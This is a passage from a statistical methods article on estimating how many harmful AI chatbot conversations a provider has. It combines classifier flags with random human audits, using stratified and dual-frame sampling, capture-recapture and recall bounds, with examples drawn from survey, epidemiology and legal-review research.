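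Even the small gap between the last two rows comes from how the audits are allocated. A dual-frame design with about 8,560 audits from the log and 1,440 from the flags would have the Neyman group sizes on average, and its standard error would also be 0.037.

### Why oversampling helps and knowing the flags hardly does

The method in the second row uses the flags only after the sample is drawn, and it barely improves the estimate. A stratified sample of 200 flagged and 9,800 unflagged outputs, in proportion to the groups' sizes, would do no better.

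The variance of the estimated number of harms from a simple random sample has three parts. About 6% comes from the chance that the sample contains too many or too few flagged conversations, and poststratification or proportional stratification removes only this part. Another 60% comes from uncertainty about which flagged conversations are harmful, and the last third comes from harms among unflagged conversations. Increasing the number of flagged audits from 200 to 1,610 reduces the second part from 180,000 to about 22,000. This leaves fewer audits for unflagged conversations, which raises the third part from about 100,000 to 117,000, but the sum of the two parts still falls from about 280,000 to 139,000.

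The balance can be quite different where the outcome is common. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested both steps on sets of AI outputs that people had already judged in full. They grouped the outputs into ten bins by an automatic judge's score and drew a quarter of the outputs for labeling. In eight tests on human preferences, the mean squared error of sampling without the bins was 1.07 to 1.62 times that of proportional sampling from the bins. In tests on 19 question-answering systems, where people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer, the ratio was nearly 3 for one system.

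Unequal allocation was much less dependable. Liu and colleagues predicted the variation within each bin from the judge's scores and allocated labels accordingly. Compared with proportional allocation, this lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by 49.5% in the best case, but raised it by 71.7% in the worst. They recommend proportional sampling within score bins as a starting point. That is poor advice for rare harms, because it would leave the provider in the example at 0.053 points. But their worst case shows how unequal quotas can go wrong. The judge had given one bin of answers scores close to 1, which implied that almost all were supported and that the bin varied little, so the rule cut it from 25 labels to five. People had accepted only 77% of those answers, so the bin needed more than 25 labels.

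### Allocating without knowing the harm rates

Neyman's formula requires the standard deviation within each stratum, which the provider doesn't have until it has audited some conversations. When harms are rare, trusting the classifier's low scores for the unflagged group is dangerous because it leads the provider to audit too few of those conversations.

Moderate mistakes in the estimates used to allocate audits increase the standard error only a little. Suppose the provider believes recall is 95% when it is 67%. It would expect about 105 harms among the unflagged conversations instead of 1,000, and would put about 3,720 audits on the flags. Its standard error would be 0.041 points instead of 0.037. Liu and colleagues also found it safer to make the judge's probabilities less extreme before allocating, which reduced the error in 20 of 27 configurations. Making them more extreme increased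 it in 26.

A small pilot sample is a poor basis for dividing audits between flagged and unflagged outputs. With 500 unflagged audits, there is a 60% chance of finding no harm. The estimated standard deviation for that group would then be zero, and the formula would assign every remaining audit to flagged outputs. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes an algorithm that avoids this by basing the allocation on a random draw from the plausible variances instead of a single estimate, so it keeps sampling groups whose variance is still uncertain. More simply, a provider that audits every month can pool the findings of earlier months and keep at least, say, half the audits in the unflagged group.

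Fixing the quotas in advance also avoids a bias that can arise when labels from a pilot determine where the next audits go and all the labels are then pooled. When Liu and colleagues pooled labels this way for the question-answering systems, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

### Recall sets a ceiling

Suppose the provider could audit every flag without counting those audits toward its 10,000, and use all 10,000 on the unflagged group. No allocation between the two groups could give a lower variance. The remaining variance would come only from harms that the classifier missed.

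For rare harms, the variance of an estimated count from a simple random sample of *n* is close to *N* × *H*/*n*, where *N* is the number of conversations in the group and *H* the number of harms among them. In the whole log, that is *N* × *H*/*n* with all the harms. In the unflagged group *N* is almost as large, but only a fraction 1 − recall of the harms remain. The ratio of the two variances is therefore about

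1/(1 − recall).

With a recall of two thirds, the variance can fall by a factor of at most about 3. In the example, the exact variances are 299,100 for the simple random sample and 97,900 for the unflagged group alone, a ratio of 3.06. The ratio slightly exceeds 3 because the unflagged group is 2% smaller than the log. The standard error at this ceiling is 0.031 points. Neyman allocation reduces the variance by a smaller factor, 2.15, because it must use some of its audits on flagged outputs.

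The ceiling on the gain rises quickly with recall, but the actual gain rises more slowly. If the classifier still flagged 20,000 conversations but caught 90% of the harms, the ceiling would be about 10 and the gain from Neyman allocation about 5. At 50% recall, the ceiling would be 2 and the gain 1.6. A classifier that misses half the harms can therefore at best halve the number of audits needed, however few false alarms it raises.

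A provider should therefore give recall more weight when choosing a threshold for sampling than when choosing one for blocking conversations. If it could remove half of the flagged conversations without losing any harms, precision would rise from 10% to 20% and the gain would rise from 2.15 to about 2.4. If it instead loosened the threshold, doubling the flags to 40,000 and catching 80% of the harms, precision would fall to 6% but the gain would rise to about 2.7.

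### Several strata by classifier score

Most classifiers produce a score, and using a single threshold discards much of the information in that score. The provider can keep its flags and also put conversations that scored just below the threshold in their own stratum.

Say that 80,000 of the unflagged conversations are near misses of this kind and contain 600 of the 1,000 missed harms. The other 900,000 contain 400. Neyman allocation over the three groups is then as follows:

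| Group | Conversations | Harms | Size × standard deviation | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 1,880 |
| Near misses | 80,000 | 600 | 6,900 | 2,170 |
| Low scores | 900,000 | 400 | 18,970 | 5,950 |

The standard error falls from 0.037 to 0.032 points, which is what a random sample of about 29,400 conversations would give. This is close to the old ceiling, which no longer applies because the top two groups together contain 87% of the harms. A real provider's gain would depend on whether its missed harms have scores near the threshold. If the classifier misses a kind of harm entirely, conversations containing it will be scattered through the lowest group, and extra strata won't help.

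Using more strata can increase the error. In one of Liu and colleagues' data sets, spreading 100 labels over 40 strata left 30 of them with two labels each, and fewer, coarser strata gave a lower error. Rare harms make this worse, because a few audits in a stratum will usually find no harms and so give no usable estimate of its variance.

After stratifying on the scores, the provider could also use them to correct the estimate, for instance by adjusting it downward when the sampled conversations in a stratum have unusually high scores. Liu and colleagues calculated the best possible linear correction from the complete human labels. After ten-bin stratification, it reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%, and corrections fitted to the sampled labels usually achieved less. A provider that combines model predictions with human labels should also change how it allocates the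 labeling across strata. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) derives a Neyman-type rule based on the variation in the prediction errors, so people should check most heavily where the predictions are least reliable.

### Sampling in proportion to the score

Stratification by score can be made so fine that each conversation has its own chance of selection, as in the Pinterest system that Dobi and colleagues describe. The estimate then weights each harmful conversation by one divided by its expected number of selections.

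Making a conversation's chance of being audited proportional to its score is a mistake, even if the scores are perfect. Suppose each score equals the true probability of harm in the three groups above. Of 10,000 draws, about 6,670 would fall on flagged conversations, 2,000 on near misses and only 1,330 on low scores. The auditors would expect to find 0.6 harms in the low-score group, each with a weight of 675. The standard error would be 0.055 points, the same as for a simple random sample.

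That result follows from the variance formula. With *n* draws, the variance is (Σ1/*q* − *H*²)/*n*, where *H* is the number of harms, *q* is a conversation's chance of selection on each draw, and the sum is over all the harms. Under simple random sampling, 1/*q* is one million for every harm. Under proportional-to-score sampling, it is small for the many harms with high scores and very large for the few with low scores, and with perfect scores it still averages one million.

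The best rule makes each item's sampling probability proportional to the square root of its contribution to the variance, which *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes as the continuous version of Neyman allocation. For a rare harm with probability *p*, that contribution is *p*(1 − *p*), or nearly *p*, so a conversation that is 100 times as likely to be harmful should be about 10 times as likely to be audited. In the example, this rule gives a standard error of 0.032, the same as sampling from the three strata.

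Real scores are imperfect, and scoring a harmful conversation too low can badly distort the estimate. If a harmful conversation had a score of 0.00001, proportional sampling would give it a weight of about 30,000. In most months it would not be sampled, and the estimate would be slightly low. In the rare month when it was, that single audit would add 3 percentage points to an estimate that should be 0.3%. The estimator would still be unbiased, but the figure published that month would be far too high. Under the square-root rule the weight would be about 1,000, and the audit would still add 0.1 points.

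Giving every conversation a minimum chance of selection limits how large the weights can get. If the provider makes half its draws with equal probability from the whole log and the other half by score, no weight can exceed 200. The dual-frame design also limits the weights, because its log sample can include any conversation. With 9,000 log audits, the largest weight is 111.1.

Survey statisticians also face unequal weights when they combine a full list with a sample of a small fraction of everyone else. In slides on dual-frame design, Lohr gives an example where listed units have a weight of 1 and sampled units have a weight of 6,000. One published remedy shrinks the estimate for the unlisted group toward the data from the list. But Lohr points out that this may restore the bias the complete frame was meant to remove, and prefers to address unequal weights in the survey design.

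### When audits have different costs

If flagged conversations cost more to audit because they are longer or need a specialist, the provider should compare the reduction in variance per dollar instead of per audit. The number of audits in each group should then be proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of the cost of auditing one of its conversations. If the budget covers 10,000 audits of unflagged conversations, and flagged conversations cost four times as much to audit, the provider would audit about 690 flagged and 7,230 unflagged conversations, with a standard error of 0.043 points.

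Sometimes the cost belongs to the list and not to the conversation. A moderation team that works from the flag list may see the suspect passage highlighted and need only a quarter of the time, while auditors of the log sample read everything from the start. Hartley's allocation is for this case. For a given θ, the variance is *V*<sub>A</sub>/*n*<sub>A</sub> + *V*<sub>B</sub>/*n*<sub>B</sub>. *V*<sub>A</sub> is the variance from a single log audit, multiplied up to the whole log, with flagged harms counted as θ and unflagged ones as 1. *V*<sub>B</sub> is the corresponding figure for the flag list, with each harm counted as 1 − θ. The best sample sizes are

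*n*<sub>A</sub> : *n*<sub>B</sub> = √(*V*<sub>A</sub>/*c*<sub>A</sub>) : √(*V*<sub>B</sub>/*c*<sub>B</sub>),

where *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the costs per audit. One then tries different values of θ and keeps the one with the smallest variance.

With equal costs, this gives about 8,550 log audits and 1,450 flag audits, a θ of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.037 points, which again matches the stratified design. When flag audits cost a quarter as much, the same budget pays for about 9,170 log audits and 3,300 flag audits. The total number of audits rises by a quarter, but the standard error only falls to 0.035 points. Cheaper flag audits can never bring it below 0.031 points, because they don't find harms that the flags missed. The highlighting could also bias the auditors' labels by enough to outweigh the gain.

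### When a dual-frame design is still needed

Stratification requires the flag status of all million conversations before sampling, whereas a dual-frame estimate requires it only for the sampled ones. Lohr advises that a dual-frame survey may not be worth its extra complexity when costs are equal or the overlap is this small, and Waksberg was similarly wary of complicated schemes without a large benefit. The added complexity is worthwhile when nobody can mark the flags on the log in advance.

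An outside monitoring service might keep the flags while the provider keeps the log, and privacy rules might stop either from handing over its records. Lohr notes that an organization unwilling to disclose individual records may still share summary statistics. With simple random samples, the monitoring service would only have to report how many conversations it flagged, how many it audited and how many of those were harmful. The provider would still need to know which conversations in its own sample were flagged. If it can't find that out, it can't correct for the overlap and should use the log sample alone.

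Sometimes the provider learns only during the audit whether a conversation was flagged. For example, the flags may be user complaints filed without a conversation identifier, and an auditor may have to read to the end of a conversation to see that the user complained. The provider can then either keep every audit and weight the overlap, or check for a flag first and drop the flagged conversations. Wolter, Tao and colleagues (2015), in *Optimum allocation for a dual-frame telephone survey*, compared the same options for samples of landline and cell phone numbers. A survey could interview everyone in the cell phone sample, or first ask whether they also had a landline and interview only those without one. They assumed that a cell phone interview took twice as many hours as a landline interview, and tried six populations with three levels of screening time. Screening gave the lower variance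 in all six populations when it took the least time, but interviewing everyone gave the lower variance in three of them when screening took the most time.

The case for screening is much weaker with flags than with phones. In Wolter and colleagues' example, about 69% of the adults with cell phones also had landlines, so screening avoided many expensive interviews with people whom the survey could reach more cheaply by landline. A log sample of 9,000 contains only about 180 flagged conversations, and the provider wants 1,610. If audits cost the same from either list, those 180 simply replace audits that the provider would otherwise have drawn from the flags, so screening them out would save almost nothing even if checking for flags were free. Auditors may also misjudge whether a conversation was flagged. Lohr reports that in the National Survey of America's Families, 7% of households that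 had said they had no phone turned out to have one.

Finally, the samples may already exist, as when a quality team has audited 5,000 random conversations and a moderation team has audited 5,000 flagged ones. It is then too late to stratify, but poststratified dual-frame weights give a standard error of 0.045 points, compared with 0.077 for the quality team's sample alone. This works only if the moderation team's labels meet the same standard as the quality team's. Lohr cites a study by James Lepkowski and Robert Groves of surveys that added a cheaper telephone sample to a complete area sample. The best share of the budget to spend on the telephone sample shrank as its bias grew, and reached zero when the bias was 9% of the expected estimate.

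## Whether flags that miss some harms can serve as an incomplete frame

The flag list in the running example omits 1,000 of the 3,000 harmful conversations. Survey statisticians often work with incomplete lists, such as a registry of licensed anglers that leaves out people who fish without a licence. A provider can use its flags in the same way if every unflagged conversation has a known, nonzero chance of being audited by a person, and people also audit a sample of the flagged ones. Replacing those audits with automated labels would add the labels' errors to the estimate.

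The argument is short. Because the flag frame lies inside the log frame, the log sample can measure the harms that the flags missed.

### Why the misses need not be random

One objection is that classifiers do not miss harms at random. They may miss harms in one language, or harms that are politely worded, and these may be very different from the harms they catch.

The estimator does not assume that the classifier misses harms at random. It only requires the provider to select outputs for audit at random. A missed harm with a 1% chance of selection has a weight of 100, so its average contribution to the estimate is 0.01 × 100 = 1, whatever the reason the classifier missed it. On average, the contributions therefore add up to the true number of missed harms.

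Clustering does not reduce the precision of a simple random sample either. Suppose all 1,000 missed harms are in one language, which accounts for 20,000 of the 980,000 unflagged conversations. A simple random sample of 8,390 unflagged conversations would include about 171 in that language. About 5% of those would be harmful, so the sample would contain between eight and nine harms on average. The average and variance would be the same if the harms were spread evenly over the log.

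Epidemiologists use this design to count cases of disease. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) combines a list of known cases, which can be unrepresentative in any way, with a random sample called an anchor stream. In one simulation, 500 of 10,000 people had been infected. People with symptoms were more likely to get tested, and the list contained about 38% of the cases. Over 10,000 repetitions, the list combined with a random sample of 1,000 people gave an average estimate of 499.9 cases. The standard deviation was 52, compared with 65 for the random sample alone.

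They also applied the method to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta, to count those whose cancer had returned. Hospital reports supplied 64 confirmed recurrences. A random sample of 200 patients contained 31, of which 12 were already on the list and 19 were not. Leaving out the listed cases, the sample covered 188 of the remaining 965 patients, so the estimate was

64 + 19 × 965/188 ≈ 161.5.

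The list had apparently missed about 60% of the recurrences, a much higher share than the classifier misses in the running example. Adding the list to the random sample still narrowed the 95% interval from 118–210 to 130–204.

Every conversation's chance of selection must be both positive and known. If the chance is zero for some conversations, the estimate leaves out the harms in them. In the earlier example with three score groups, a provider might skip the 900,000 conversations with the lowest scores because an auditor would read 2,250 of them to find one harm. Skipping them would remove 400 harms from the estimate and lower the rate from 0.3% to 0.26%. If the chance is positive but the provider has it wrong, for instance because half of the long transcripts fail to load in the audit tool, harms in long transcripts will count for half of what they should.

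### What audits of flags alone can establish

Auditing only flagged outputs reveals almost nothing about the harms that the flags miss, as the confirmed count showed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) for any filter that decides which items people review, such as a search that selects documents for a lawsuit.

Their proof relies on the extreme case in which every unflagged item is relevant, which here means harmful. Labels for flagged items cannot rule that case out, so a valid upper limit on the number of misses must count every unflagged item as a possible miss. In the example, even after an audit of all 20,000 flags, the total number of harms could be anywhere from 2,000 to 982,000. The higher figure is implausible, but the reasons for rejecting it come from outside the audit.

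Lohr suggests that when a complete frame costs too much to sample, it may be better to restrict the target population to what the available frames cover. The provider would then report that 0.2% of conversations contained a harm that its classifier flagged and a person confirmed. That statement is accurate, but the figure would change whenever the classifier changed.

### Borrowing recall from a benchmark

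Dividing the confirmed count by the classifier's recall estimates the total number of harms, provided the recall is for this month's traffic. If the classifier catches two thirds of harms in that traffic, then 2,000 confirmed flags imply 2,000/(2/3) = 3,000 harms. Recall measured on a test set may be different.

A recent test of Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages on platforms with young users, shows how much the figure can vary (Tuzhykov, 2026, in *SITO*). The test used 2,332 synthetic cases, about half of them harmful, in six categories: payment fraud, recruitment of money mules, social engineering, romance scams, gambling harm and bullying. The cases are mostly messages between people, not chatbot outputs. The vendor engaged a company to commission and fund the study.

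The last column below shows how many harms a provider would infer from 2,000 confirmed flags if it used each recall figure.

| Harmful test cases | Recall | Implied harms |
|---|---|---|
| English, all categories | 88.6% | 2,260 |
| English, payment fraud (lowest category) | 84.9% | 2,360 |
| English, money-mule recruitment (highest category) | 94.1% | 2,130 |
| Original Ukrainian | 92.6% | 2,160 |
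| Surzhyk, a mix of Ukrainian and Russian | 97.9% | 2,040 |
| Messages from perpetrators, all languages | 95.1% | 2,100 |
| Third-party reports of ongoing harm, all languages | 63.6% | 3,150 |
| English text from a held-out generator | 67.9% | 2,950 |

Language and category, which a provider would probably check first, made a modest difference. Recall was no lower in Ukrainian than in English, although the vendor lists Ukrainian as a beta language. Of the 238 cases that existed in both languages, the service got four right only in English and seven right only in Ukrainian.

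The speaker's role mattered much more. The service caught nearly all messages from perpetrators but missed more than a third of the reports by bystanders. Tuzhykov sent these without the optional settings that the service offers for reports of harm. Recall may also depend on which model wrote the text. Claude and Gemini models wrote almost all of the test cases, and recall on their text was 93.6% and 89.5%, respectively. Recall was 67.9% on cases by a Qwen model, but only 28 of those were harmful, and the 95% interval runs from 49% to 82%.

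Overall recall is an average over kinds of harm, weighted by how common each kind is. On all the harmful test cases, it was 91.1%. If bystander reports made up half of the harms instead of 9%, and the other two roles a quarter each, it would fall to about 78% with the same classifier. The provider cannot take the right weights from its confirmed flags, which underrepresent the kinds that the classifier misses most often. The provider could divide the confirmed count for each kind by the recall for that kind and add up the results. This corrects for a different mix, but it assumes that recall for each kind is the same as on the test cases, and it cannot correct for a kind of harm that the classifier never catches.

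The benchmark's confidence interval doesn't reflect any of this, because it covers only the error from having a limited number of test cases. For English recall it runs from 86.1% to 90.7%, which implies between about 2,210 and 2,320 harms. If recall on live traffic were two thirds, as in the running example, the true number would be 3,000, far above that range.

### Extending a model to unflagged conversations

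A more elaborate approach fits a statistical model to the audited flags and uses it to estimate what the unflagged conversations contain. Lohr describes two versions.

In one, the model predicts the label from features recorded for every conversation, such as its length, its language and the classifier's score. The provider applies the model to unflagged conversations and adds up the predictions. This works only if the relationship learned from flagged conversations also predicts without bias for unflagged ones. Among flagged conversations, the harmful share might fall steadily as the score falls, and several curves might fit that pattern about equally well. A curve that predicts a harmful share of 0.02% among unflagged conversations would imply 196 missed harms, while one that predicts 0.2% would imply 1,960. Auditing more flagged conversations would estimate the curve more precisely above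 the threshold but would not test how it continues below.

In the other version, the provider estimates each conversation's probability of being on the list and weights each confirmed harm by one divided by that probability. Lohr notes that every probability must be positive and that, among conversations with the same features, being on the list must be unrelated to the outcome.

A classifier with a fixed threshold makes it hard to satisfy both requirements. If the features include the classifier's score, they determine the flag, so among conversations with the same features the flag is unrelated to harm. But every conversation below the threshold has zero probability of being flagged. If the provider leaves out the score, the probabilities may all be positive, but harmful conversations will be flagged more often than harmless ones with the same features, because the classifier is designed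 to detect harm.

### Adding user reports as a second list

Users also report harmful outputs, which gives the provider a second incomplete list. Suppose they reported 300 of the 3,000 harmful conversations, and the classifier flagged 270 of those:

| Harmful conversations | Reported | Not reported | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 1,730 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |

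Even if people audit every flag and every report, they will find only 2,030 harms. The other 970 are on neither list.

Capture-recapture methods try to estimate that missing number from the overlap. Biologists developed them to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turned up in a second catch. With two lists, *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) gives the estimate as the number on the first list only, times the number on the second list only, divided by the number on both. Here that is

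1,730 × 30/270 ≈ 192,

for a total of 2,222 harms. Equivalently, the classifier flagged 90% of the reported harms, so one divides 2,000 by 0.9.

The estimate is far too low because the formula assumes that the lists are independent, and they aren't. Users reported 13.5% of the flagged harms but only 3% of the unflagged ones, as would be expected if blatant harms were easier for both people and software to notice. If the lists had been independent, the overlap would have been 200 instead of 270, and the formula would have given 3,000. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that this kind of positive dependence is common in health and population surveillance.

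Dependence can also be negative. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) points out that being on one list may keep someone off another. If the provider blocks many flagged outputs before users see them, users can't report those outputs. With an overlap of 100, the same formula would give 6,000 harms, twice the true number.

We cannot tell from the counts on the lists whether the dependence is positive or negative, because the answer depends on the number of harms on neither list. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, argue that if no assumption about the missing group is justified in context, one should not publish an estimate. They reanalysed four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war, which together recorded 4,400 deaths. Assuming two of the lists were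 independent gave a total of 9,691, while a different assumption, which earlier researchers had used with the same lists, gave 16,941.

They recommend varying the assumed dependence to see how much the result changes. With two lists, one divides the estimate of the missing group by a factor ξ, which is 1 for independent lists and smaller when they are positively dependent. In the Kosovo analysis, they tried values as low as 0.7, which raised the total from 9,691 to 12,942. For the provider, ξ = 0.7 would raise the estimate only from 2,222 to about 2,300. The provider would have to assume a value near 0.2 to reach 3,000, and nothing in the lists supports choosing that value over another.

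A random sample of the log can replace the user reports as the second list, which makes the two lists independent by design. In a sample of 10,000, auditors would expect to find 30 harms, 20 of them flagged by the classifier, so dividing 2,000 by 20/30 gives an estimate of 3,000 harms. This is the valid form of the recall correction, but it is inefficient because it uses the sample only to estimate recall. If auditors had also checked every flag, the standard error would be about 390 harms. Adding the 2,000 confirmed flags to 100 times the number of unflagged harms in the sample would reduce it to about 320. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) uses this approach for disease registries.

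User reports can still help if the provider merges them with the flags. Doerfler and colleagues treat several incomplete lists as a single list of everyone who appears on any of them. The random sample is then needed only to measure what is on none of the lists. In the example, though, the reports add just 30 harms to the 2,000 that the classifier caught, so merging them reduces the variance from missed harms by about 3%. The reports may be mainly useful for finding kinds of harm that the classifier does not recognize.

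### How many unflagged audits are enough

An unbiased estimate can still be very poor if the unflagged sample is small. Suppose the provider audits all 20,000 flags but only 1,000 unflagged conversations. About one unflagged conversation in 980 is harmful, so the chance of finding none is (1 − 1/980)<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 36%. If the audit finds none, the estimate is 2,000 harms and the apparent recall is 100%.

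Finding no harms in the audit sample still limits how many the flags could have missed. The usual 95% upper bound is the largest harmful share that would leave at least a 5% chance of finding none. For *n* audits it is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*, an approximation called the "rule of three". With 1,000 audits, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% of 980,000, or 2,940 missed harms, and the exact formula gives about 2,930. The provider could say only that the harm rate was between 0.2% and 0.49% and that recall was at least 41%.

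| Unflagged audits | Chance of finding no harm | Missed harms allowed if none found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 28,900 |
| 1,000 | 36% | 2,930 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 980 |
| 8,390 | 0.02% | 350 |

The second column shows that a provider that publishes only its point estimate is more likely to report perfect recall if it audits fewer unflagged conversations, which gives it an incentive to audit less. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns of this incentive in legal document searches, where the people who run a search may also evaluate it. Webber also shows that small samples can overstate recall even when they usually include relevant documents that the search missed. In one example, a search had retrieved 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%, but estimates based on samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents averaged 31%.

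Finding one harm changes the upper bound a great deal. If the provider found one in the 1,000 unflagged audits, it would estimate 980 missed harms, with an upper bound of about 4,640. With the 8,390 unflagged audits of the Neyman allocation, it would expect to find eight or nine harms. If it found nine, the upper bound would be about 1,830.

Sample sizes from other fields can be misleading here. Lawyers use "elusion" for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a fixation in that field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Two percent of the provider's unflagged conversations is 19,600, more than six times the total number of harms. The two-point margin is the worst case, for shares near one half, and the same sample gives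 a smaller margin when harms are rare. But even a sample with no harms would only limit the missed harms to about 1,220, which could be more than a third of all harms.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that there is a limit to how far a cleverer audit can reduce the number of labels. Their limit applies to audits that are valid at the 95% level wherever the missed items lie, and that have at least a 95% chance of showing there are fewer than *m* misses when there are none. Any such audit must label, on average, at least 0.9 × *N*/*m* of the *N* unflagged items, even if the auditors also label every flagged item and use earlier labels to choose each new item. To show that there were fewer than 100 missed harms, the provider would need to label at least 8,820 unflagged items on average. A simple random sample would need about 28,900, with no harms found among them.

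The classifier's scores do not remove this limit, because the guarantee must hold even if the missed harms have the lowest scores. The scores can still reduce the typical error, as they did in the stratified designs.

### Conversations missing from the log

The argument so far relies on the log frame being complete. If users delete some conversations before the provider draws its sample, or the provider never stores others, no combination of flags and log audits will measure the harms in those conversations.

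Suppose users had 1,050,000 conversations in the month and deleted 50,000 of them. If 1% of the deleted conversations were harmful, because people tend to delete exchanges that upset or embarrass them, the true rate would be 3,500 in 1,050,000, or 0.33%. The rate in the log would still be 0.3%. Without any information about the deleted conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.29% to 5.05%, even with a perfect measurement of the log.

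The National Survey of America's Families had a gap of this kind. To save money, its designers left out areas where few households lacked a telephone. They expected these areas to contain less than a tenth of each state's phoneless households, but Lohr reports that later data suggested the share may have been higher. The survey team scaled up the weights of the phoneless households it reached. Such a correction works if the missing units resemble the sampled ones, and a provider has little reason to assume this about conversations that users chose to delete.

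A provider would do better to select conversations for audit at random as they happen and keep them until someone has read them. Where privacy rules forbid this, the provider should say that its rate covers only retained conversations and publish how many conversations it could not sample.

Uneven retention causes a different error. Suppose the provider keeps flagged conversations for a year but deletes unflagged ones after a month, and half of the unflagged conversations are gone when it draws its sample. The remaining log has 510,000 conversations and 2,500 harms, a rate of 0.49%. The provider can correct this by multiplying the harmful share of the surviving unflagged conversations by the original count of 980,000, if the deleted half had about the same harmful share. But if the deleted half came from the first two weeks of the month, and the provider fixed a fault in the second week,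 the two halves could have quite different harmful shares.

A flagged conversation can also remain on the flag list after it is deleted from the log, in which case the frames are no longer nested. Conversations that are only on the flag list form a third domain, which only the flag sample can represent, so it does so with its full weight.

### When the classifier changes

Classifiers change often. Tuzhykov notes that new releases of Tuteliq Detect appeared almost daily during the study. Between two releases a day apart, recall on the whole test set rose from 90.5% to 94.3%. In the later run, most requests also specified the type of conversation, but recall rose even more, from 90.0% to 97.3%, on the 443 cases whose requests were unchanged. The vendor had changed only the software around the model. Even without a new release, 3.2% of cases got a different decision in at least one of three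 identical runs.

The estimated harm rate remains unbiased if the provider uses the flags recorded at the time, even when they come from several versions of the flagging system with different thresholds. Flags assigned by coin toss would also give an unbiased estimate, though they would not make it more precise.

Measures that rely on the flags alone do change with recall. If recall rose from 90.5% to 94.3% while the number of harms stayed the same, the count of confirmed flags would rise by about 4%, and a dashboard based on that count would show harm increasing. Correcting the new count with the earlier release's recall would overestimate the number of harms by the same percentage.

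The provider also has to fix the flagging rule before it sees the audit labels. Suppose audits of 1,000 unflagged conversations find one harm, with a score just below the threshold. An engineer could lower the threshold slightly so that this conversation counts as flagged, then report no misses among the remaining audits. The bound on missed harms would appear to fall from about 4,640 to 2,930, although the new threshold might catch hardly any harms beyond the one the auditors already found. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow using audit labels to improve a filter but require a fresh sample to certify the new version.

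A provider that wants to compare ten thresholds can list them in advance and allow each bound a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%, which gives 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once. With 1,000 audits below each threshold and no harms found, a bound of 2,930 missed harms would rise to about 5,180. The provider can avoid this increase if it also fixes the maximum acceptable number of missed harms in advance and tests the thresholds in order, from the loosest, which flags the most conversations, to the strictest, stopping at the first failure. Each test can then allow a 5% chance of error, because the procedure can approve an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one in the sequence passes by chance.

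## Evidence from farm and fishing surveys

If a provider misrecords which audited items in its log sample were also on the flag list, a dual-frame estimate counts some harms twice and leaves others out. Statisticians have had to determine who was on a list by asking people or matching names and addresses. In a survey of anglers in North Carolina, mistakes about who was on the list lowered the estimate by more than a fifth.

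### Why farm surveys discarded part of the area sample

According to Lohr, agriculture prompted many of the later developments in multiple-frame theory. Most dual-frame farm surveys use the same questionnaire for a sample from a list of farms and a sample of land areas. Interviewers visiting the sampled areas find both listed and unlisted farms. Early surveys often kept only the unlisted farms from the area sample and relied on the list sample for the rest, which is the screening estimator with θ = 0.

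Discarding the listed farms from the area sample reduces precision only slightly if the list sample measures them much better. A list can record each farm's size, so the survey can sample large farms heavily. An area sample picks up only a few large farms and gives each a large weight. Suppose the area sample's estimate of the livestock on listed farms has five times the standard error of the list sample's estimate. Ignoring covariances, the best θ is 1/26, or about 0.04, and using it instead of zero reduces the standard error of the overlap total by only 2%.

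Using a single θ for all listed farms can miss a larger reduction in variance, because the area sample may measure the small ones quite well. Suppose both samples have a variance of 100 for small farms, while for large farms the list sample has a variance of 100 and the area sample 2,400. Screening gives the overlap total a variance of 200, and the best single θ lowers it to 185. Stratifying the overlap, with a θ of 0.5 for small farms and 0.04 for large ones, lowers it to 146. To stratify, the survey has to find out which size group the list assigns to each listed farm in the area sample.

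With flags, stratifying the overlap helps only if the provider samples some flags more heavily than others. Suppose 5,000 of its 20,000 flags have high scores and 15,000 have low scores, and it uses 900 of its 1,000 flag audits on the high-score flags. The 9,000 log audits should include about 45 high-score flags and 135 low-score ones. Pooling the audits within each group makes θ 45/945, or 0.05, for high-score flags and 135/235, or 0.57, for low-score flags. If the provider discarded the log sample's flagged audits, it would lose more than half of its information about low-score flags.

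### The angler survey

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration estimates how many fishing trips people make in each coastal state. Its older telephone survey called households at random, and only about 5% of contacts in urban areas reached an angler. State licence registries list anglers directly, but they omit people who are exempt from licensing or fish illegally. Several pilot surveys therefore combined a household frame with a registry. *A method to correct for frame membership error in dual frame estimators* (Lin, Liu and Stokes, 2019) analyses one of these pilots, a mail survey of saltwater fishing in North Carolina in November and December 2009.

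The first sample came from a postal list of all households in the state. The survey mailed a short questionnaire to 900 addresses in coastal counties and 900 elsewhere, asking whether anyone in the household had fished in saltwater in the past year. It then sent a longer questionnaire to one randomly chosen angler in each household that said yes, and to a second angler if the household had more than one. The second sample came from the licence registry and had 450 people from each of three groups: coastal, non-coastal and out-of-state. They received the same long questionnaire. The survey combined the two samples using Hartley's estimator with θ fixed at one half.

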